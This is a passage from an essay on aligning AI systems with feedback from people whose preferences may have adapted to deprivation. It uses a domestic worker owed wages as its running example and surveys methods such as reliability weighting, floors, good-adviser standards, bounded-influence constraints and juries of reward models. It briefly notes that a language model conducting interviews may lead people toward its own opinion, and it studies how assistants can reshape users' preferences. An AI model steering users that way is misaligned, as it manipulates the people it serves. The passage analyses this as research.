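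A newer method assigns a weight to each comparison instead of each person. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) defines this weight as the chance that the recorded choice reflects the true preference. A choice with a weight of 1 counts fully, and one with a weight of 0.5 has no effect. A weight of 0 reverses the choice, so that a vote for A counts as a vote for B. The method first trains on all the data and then lowers the weight of choices that strongly contradict what the model has learned. The trained model's win rate did not fall as the researchers raised the share of deliberately reversed labels from 10% to 30%.

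They also proved a limit on how well any such method can detect reversed ratings when each comparison has only one rating. Even if someone knew the true difference d between two answers' scores, and reversed ratings were as common as correct ones, the best possible test for a reversed rating would still be wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|). For a two-point difference, that is 12%. For a 52% majority, where d is only 0.08, it is 48%, barely better than guessing. The method also relies on most choices being right, so if most raters had adapted, it might reverse the votes of those who had not.

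Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether reliability filters remove spammers, meaning people who click through a task without doing it properly. They used two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. One contained 123 people's judgments about harmful language, and the other a survey of 207 crowd workers about their own jobs. The filters often removed people who honestly disagreed and left the spammers in. Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, often the most popular one.

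In the survey of crowd workers, no filter identified spammers more accurately than assuming there were none. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters, because removing more moved the average answer away from what the genuine raters thought. The filter in the invented example removes 12%. A filter for adaptation could use information that the spam filters lacked, such as written reasons, but adaptation is much harder to verify than spam.

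Another option is to check whether raters are consistent with themselves, rather than whether they agree with each other. In PRISM, the typical rater whom Ghafouri and colleagues studied gave conflicting scores to more than half of the nearly identical pairs they had rated. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Such ratings seem to deserve low weight. But a consistency filter would miss a worker who steadily prefers patience, and would discount one who contradicts herself from week to week because she is starting to question her situation.

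### A change of mind or noise

Even when nobody is deprived, it is also unclear whether a new answer reflects better judgment or a lapse of attention. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied this by repeatedly asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain and their past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of five possible sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session, with their details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

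On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They changed it more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. If a developer gave workers a note about the inspectorate and 15% of them switched, the developer could not assume that the note had changed their minds, since people in this study switched about as often with no new information.

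Keswani and colleagues then fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the way they decided had changed as well as their answers. They sorted people into four groups:

| | Decision model stable | Decision model changed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers stable | 147 | 49 |
| Answers unstable | 55 | 153 |

People whose answers were stable tended to use fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have got tired and started taking a shortcut. A developer should follow their later choices in the first case and their earlier choices in the second, but can't distinguish the two cases from the recorded choices. The 153 people who were unstable in both respects kept changing how much importance they gave to different features, and AI models trained on their choices predicted them badly. For one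 type of model trained separately on each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group.

Existing methods assume that the developer already knows which kind of change has happened. Some give more weight to a person's latest choices, which makes sense if she has been learning. Others treat contradictions as noise and limit their effect on the result. Neither approach is safe when her approval may have adapted to her circumstances. A worker who demanded her wages last year and prefers patience this year may have learned how the inspectorate treats people, or she may have lost hope. Giving more weight to her latest rating would preserve any loss of hope, while treating the change as noise could discard what she had learned.

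The study's participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions over a few days, and it didn't test what happens when someone becomes poorer or escapes a bad employer. But its main conclusion applies to the worker as well. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone, even repeated ones, can't show why a person changed her mind, and that developers need to collect people's reasons too. Wu's experiment suggests that developers should ask for those reasons before the worker chooses, when she has no choice to justify yet.

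## Correcting without discounting anyone's feedback

A developer who can't tell whether the domestic worker has lost hope or learned from experience can still count her rating in full if they change the question she answers, limit what approval can justify, or change how the system combines people's ratings. Each option still requires a judgment about deprivation, but it need not be a judgment about how far to believe her.

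### Changing the question

The worker had only two answers to choose from. A third answer could advise her to wait for now but to write down the dates she has worked, save her employer's messages and find out the deadline for a claim. If she prefers the third answer, she probably still wants the money, and the developer has learned this without discounting any feedback.

Missing information can change ratings a good deal. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop online with the help of a chatbot. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Shoppers rated the chatbot out of five, and those who bought something then found out whether it met the requirement. For a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 after this stage, and the regret rate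 was 64%. For a chatbot trained on feedback given after the evaluator saw a simulated outcome, the average rating barely changed (3.69 and 3.71), and the regret rate was 23%. In training, language models rather than people gave the feedback and simulated the outcomes.

Before the worker rates the two answers, a developer could similarly show her the likely results of waiting and of complaining. This would correct a mistaken forecast but might not raise a lowered expectation. The researchers told the shoppers what to want, whereas the worker may see that waiting will cost her the wages and still not mind. The developer could also slant the simulation, as it could a written note, by leaving out the risk of dismissal.

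Even small changes to a question can steer people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short routes in a driving game, where a vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. They tried to get people to judge the routes by a particular standard, such as the points collected or how close the driving came to the best possible. People conformed closely to either of these standards when the interface showed the relevant calculation or when they had been trained to use it. Changing only the wording had a significant effect for some standards in some settings. The points stayed the same throughout, so people were making different choices based on the same values.

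The worker might likewise give one reply to "Which answer would get you more money?" and another to "Which is the wiser decision, given what could go wrong?" A developer who wants fewer workers to choose patience can word the question to get that result. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing whether a preference stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. For instance, the developer could tell some workers that six in ten complainants recover their wages and others that four in ten recover nothing. Ghafouri and colleagues also observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. The worker may find the answer advising patience more helpful because it comforts her, so the developer could ask about comfort and usefulness separately.

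Asking for reasons can turn into a conversation. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses dialogue with a language model to help people work out and state what they want. One interview question in *Label from Somewhere* (2026) points out an apparent conflict between a rater's answer and explanation, and asks the rater to talk it through. An interviewer could ask the worker why she chose patience but wrote that she would complain if her job were safe. She could then explain herself, so no classifier would have to guess. But a language model conducting the interview might lead her towards its own opinion, as models often do when they give advice.

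A developer could also ask the worker what she would want the system to tell her daughter in the same situation. Someone who has learned to expect little for herself may expect more for people she loves. If she chooses patience for herself but a complaint for her daughter, the difference might reflect those low expectations. It might also reflect different circumstances, since the daughter may have other job offers or be able to move back home if she lost her job. Asking about a friend in exactly the worker's position would be a fairer comparison. Asking about her daughter won't help, however, if the worker believes that no servant should ask for money, because she will say the same of her daughter.

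No known study has tried the daughter-or-friend question with deprived people rating AI answers. The nearest evidence is research by Treiman and colleagues, cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. People who believed their answers would train a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they favoured. Simply telling the worker that her rating will shape the advice other workers receive might therefore change how she rates.

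Group discussion, which Khader recommends, is just as untested in this setting. Workers who compare experiences may find that complaints succeed more or less often than they thought. To measure the effect, a developer could have them rate the answers privately before and after the discussion. Some people change their ratings for no reason, so the developer could compare them with workers who discussed something else.

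Whoever writes the questions makes the judgment about deprivation here. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object to "laundered" preferences, meaning preferences corrected for bias or ignorance, because the idea of a preference doesn't determine what counts as full information. They add that infinitely many comparisons are possible, so choosing which to show people requires a theory of what is worth caring about. A developer who adds the third answer about wages has assumed that wages matter to the worker. The assumption is mild, and the worker can reject it by choosing another answer, which she couldn't do if a filter had removed her rating.

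### Floors that approval cannot override

A developer could also accept every rating but set a floor, a condition that every answer must meet no matter how much people like it. The system would then choose the answer with the highest predicted approval among those that meet the condition. If the floor consisted of basic capabilities, such as those on Nussbaum's list, it would rule out any answer that denied the worker a real opportunity to claim her wages.

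Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a different floor and give approval a smaller role. The system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It can't relax these limits to be more successful, and it should decline if no answer satisfies them all. People's preferences still determine the style of an answer and reasonable trade-offs, such as how much to rely on family in old age.

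The two floors would treat answers about the withheld wages as follows:

| Answer | Capability floor | Kazeev and Phan's floor |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely states that the inspectorate turns domestic workers away | Fails | Fails |
| Advises patience and omits the inspectorate because raters disliked hearing about it | Fails, unless she can easily learn about it elsewhere | Fails |
| Helps her keep her job, as she asked, without mentioning the wages | Fails on the same condition | Probably passes |
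| Explains her options, then helps her wait | Passes | Passes |

Kazeev and Phan count an answer as dishonest if it is "strategically incomplete" in order to win approval, so the omission in the second row counts as dishonest. This covers the original case well. The third row is harder for them because the user's own goal defines success. If she still wants the wages but has stopped asking about them because she fears the answer, their floor catches the problem, provided the system can discover this. It probably doesn't catch the problem if she has given the wages up.

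Lawfulness doesn't close this gap, because it mainly bans helping with wrongdoing. It could stop the system from helping the employer cheat her, but it doesn't require the system to tell her about her rights. If the law gives domestic workers no claim to unpaid wages, the system could tell her so under either floor. But if someone asked it to help draft a better law, it would have a basis for identifying the existing law as a problem only under the capability floor.

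Kazeev and Phan do discuss attitudes that they call rational adaptations to bad institutions. In surveys they cite, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through *wasta*, or personal connections, and fewer than half in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. The first figure measures what people think happens, not what they want. Kazeev and Phan argue that an AI trained on such attitudes would strengthen those institutions by turning local common sense into ready-made advice, such as that servants should expect late wages. They would change what the system aims at, without judging anyone's rationality.

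Someone must decide which capabilities a capability floor includes and where to set the threshold, and critics such as Jaggar object that this gives the list's defenders the final say. Kazeev and Phan seem to avoid the problem by measuring each part of their floor against something other than popular opinion, such as whether a statement is true. But every answer leaves things out. To decide that omitting the inspectorate matters and omitting tax advice doesn't, a developer needs some idea of what a person in the worker's position needs.

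Critics also call their floor a Western, post-Enlightenment set of values. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from a tradition, but reply that accuracy depends on the facts, whatever tradition the standard comes from. That is convincing about whether the inspectorate accepts domestic workers, but less so about which facts a good answer must include. They answer the objection that a floor overrides democratic choice by arguing that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that developers can publish a floor for people to contest, whereas the norms hidden in pooled ratings are hard to see.

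### What a good adviser would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences as information about people's values and circumstances, and would align each AI system with standards suited to its role, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. Similarly, a legal-aid volunteer doesn't decide whether to mention the inspectorate by asking whether earlier clients enjoyed hearing about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that training already uses something like these standards, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not which answer they would want for themselves.

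For a general-purpose assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits it may not know what a person wants and doesn't assume her preference in one situation carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it informs her without pretending to know which option is best. It also respects other people's interests, so it might refuse to help the employer harm the worker.

This ideal suits the wages case well. The assistant would tell the worker about the inspectorate, the deadline and the risk of dismissal, then help with whatever she chose. It would learn from her approval of patience how to help her wait, but it wouldn't learn to leave the inspectorate out of its advice to the next worker. The developer wouldn't need to know whether she had adapted, was afraid or was well informed, since a good adviser would give her the same facts in each case.

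But developers would still have to train the assistant on people's judgments of what good assistance is. A rater who thinks a good adviser keeps servants out of trouble will give the patient answer a high score, so low expectations can still influence training through the rater's standard for good assistance instead of through the rater's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise adaptation to oppressive environments as a problem for alignment and say that an adapted preference is no more informed or rational than the one it replaced, but they don't offer a test for such adaptation.

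Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, which should be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. A domestic worker could reasonably reject a rule that forbids assistants to mention wage claims, but it is hard to see how an employer could reasonably reject a rule that requires it. In a real negotiation, though, the worker might be absent, or her employer might be in the room. They therefore allow standards that people would agree to hypothetically, and call for political institutions that make free and fair agreement possible. Someone then has to decide what the worker would reasonably reject, even when she says she has no objection.

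Kazeev and Phan criticise this approach because negotiators with harmful values may write those values into the standards, and the procedure would then appear to endorse them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply by appealing to the requirement of reasonable rejection, since a person harmed by a standard usually has reasonable grounds to reject it. But this reply works only if the requirement does more than record what the parties actually accept.

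Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the opposite of discounting for some judgments. When people disagree about what is harmful, developers might give priority to those whom the harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it. In the invented example of 1,000 raters, 52% preferred the answer that advised accepting the situation. Doubling the weight of the 300 deprived raters would raise that answer's share to about 58%. This would help if they chose it because they know the danger of retaliation, but would do harm if most of them chose it because they have lost hope. Since the proposal was about judgments of harm, a developer could give extra weight to what these raters say about retaliation but not to their overall preference for patience.

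### Limits on how far a system may change people

Standards for a good adviser say little about how months of advice might change the worker. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* builds on the model by Carroll and colleagues in which an AI system can alter the preferences it serves. Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose constraints on that influence. One of these, called bounded influence, compares what a person comes to want with the system and what she would have wanted under some baseline. In simplified notation, if θ_t is her preference state at time t with the system and θ⁰_t is the state expected under the baseline, the gap is

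Δ_t = distance(θ_t, θ⁰_t)

The system must keep the sum of the gaps within a budget B and each gap within a limit δ. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap at any one time.

Suppose θ is how strongly a worker wants to pursue her wages, on a scale from 0 to 10, B is 8 and δ is 3. The baseline is life without the assistant.

| Worker and advice | Without assistant, months 1–4 | With assistant, months 1–4 | Sum of gaps | Verdict |
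|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects her wages, hears advice to be patient | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 7, 5, 4, 4 | 12 | Forbidden |
| Already expects little, hears advice to be patient | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | Allowed |
| Already expects little, learns about her rights | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 5, 7, 8 | 15 | Forbidden |

The constraint protects the first worker from an assistant that would wear down her hopes, but it also stops the assistant from raising the second worker's. The verdicts on the second worker reverse if the developer uses a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might use a human tutor as its baseline. If the baseline were a good legal adviser who would have raised her from 3 to 8 over the four months, teaching her about her rights would create no gap, and advising patience would create a gap of 15. The developer therefore makes the judgment about deprivation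 when choosing the baseline.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient where people's existing preferences encode structural harm, such as discrimination or violence, and that preserving someone's agency may then require intervention. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any such limit requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes in values, and that there is no obvious way to do so.

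Two other constraints in *Constructive Alignment* would help the second worker more. Under one, the system may not increase factual errors that shape a person's preferences but may reduce them where the evidence is reliable, so it could correct a false belief about the inspectorate. Under another, the system must preserve a person's options when it is unsure what she wants. An assistant unsure whether she has really given up the wages would remind her of the deadline, because she can drop a claim later but can't revive one that has expired. A third constraint requires that she approve of the overall course of events at the end, which offers little protection if the advice has made her content with less.

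### A jury of reward models

Ordinary training combines everyone's ratings in one reward model, so outsiders can't see whose views prevailed. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes keeping them separate. The developer first learns a small set of scoring dimensions, V, from many people's comparisons. Each person n then has a list of weights w_n, which may be negative, and a personal reward model

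R_n = w_n V

If two of the dimensions were avoiding conflict and recovering money, the domestic worker might put most of her weight on avoiding conflict. When a user asks a question, the language model drafts several answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The developer can later recruit new people and fit only their weights, which takes much less work than starting again.

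Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated people with moral outlooks she assigned to the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. On questions about gender equality and marriage, a jury drawn equally from all three centuries most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite answer under two voting rules and the 20th-century jury's favourite under two others. Because the jurors were artificial, the test shows only that the voting rule can change which answer wins, not how often it would do so among real people.

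The same thing could happen in the wage example. Suppose 100 jurors rank three answers. The first advises the worker to wait, the second to complain now, and the third to wait while preserving her claim.

| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Wait | Keep claim alive | Complain |
| 35 | Complain | Keep claim alive | Wait |
| 25 | Keep claim alive | Complain | Wait |

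If the answer with the most first choices wins, the system advises waiting. Under instant-runoff voting, keeping the claim alive drops out because it has the fewest first choices. Its 25 supporters move to complaining, which wins by 60 to 40. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so keeping the claim alive wins with 125 points, against 95 for complaining and 80 for waiting. According to research that Freedman cites, ordinary RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count.

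All of these rules count every juror's ranking equally, but the operator chooses the jurors, the answers they rank and the voting rule. An operator who seats fewer domestic workers reduces their influence much as a filter would. With a jury, though, an auditor could see its make-up and find out how a different one would change the result.

The jury can also be revised. Freedman suggests keeping only jurors from recent rounds of recruitment and proves a limit on how far such a jury can lag behind the population. If it contains equal numbers from the last five rounds, using older jurors adds an error of at most twice the largest change between consecutive rounds. This would help if domestic workers became bolder, as many women have become more willing to reject domestic violence. But the method follows changes in either direction, so if a recession led workers to expect less, the jury would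 come to expect less too.

New jurors can express only concerns that the original scoring dimensions capture. If the first raters never worried about an employer reading their messages, a later juror's weights may have no way to represent that fear, and the developer would have to learn the dimensions again. Freedman warns that choosing the jurors, questions and voting rule involves value judgments, and that an appearance of democracy could hide unrepresentative results. For example, a jury with no domestic workers could hold an orderly vote on what to tell domestic workers about their wages.
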